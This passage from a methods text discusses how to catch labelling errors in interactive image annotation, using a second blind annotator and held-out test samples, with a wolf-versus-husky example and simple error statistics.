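A second person can catch mistakes that the first would repeat. Suppose two people sort images into two classes and each gets 10 per cent wrong, independently of the other. They will disagree on 18 per cent of the images and make the same mistake on only 1 per cent. Rechecking the images they disagree on would find nearly all the errors.

If both annotators work from the same plot, however, their errors are not independent. Both may lasso the same false group and then agree on every wrong label in it. The second annotator should therefore see the inputs one at a time in random order, without the plot or the first annotator's labels.

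The second annotator can be wrong, and may even do worse without similar images alongside, as the study by Limberg and colleagues suggests. A disagreement should therefore be reviewed rather than corrected automatically. Two people can also agree on a wrong label, for example if neither knows how wolves differ from huskies.

### Testing on data labelled without the plot

To check the model itself, the user can set aside a random sample of inputs before drawing the first plot. Someone labels these without seeing the plot, and the system never trains on them or copies labels to them. If the encoder has learned to treat wolves as huskies, it will do the same with the wolves in this sample, and the user can find the mistake by comparing the model's output with the labels.

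The held-out test can't catch a wrong label if its own labels come from the same labelling loop. If the user lassoes the held-out wolves with the huskies and labels them all as huskies, the test counts the same mistake by the model as correct. Benato and colleagues' 2024 study had a related problem, because it scored its users against copied labels.

An error in a small group can also be hard to detect from overall accuracy. If the misclassified wolves make up 2 per cent of the data, a held-out sample of 200 will contain about four of them. Getting all four wrong lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which is about one standard error for a model that is 90 per cent accurate. A more efficient check is to have someone label 30 new inputs that the model has classified as huskies. If a third are wolves, as in the original lasso, the sample will contain about ten. It will contain none of the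 huskies the model has missed, so the random sample is still needed.

A held-out sample also becomes a less reliable check if users see their score after each round, as HILL's participants did. After many rounds, a high score partly reflects choices that happened to suit those inputs. A second sample that nobody looks at until the labelling is finished avoids this, but requires labelling more inputs one by one.
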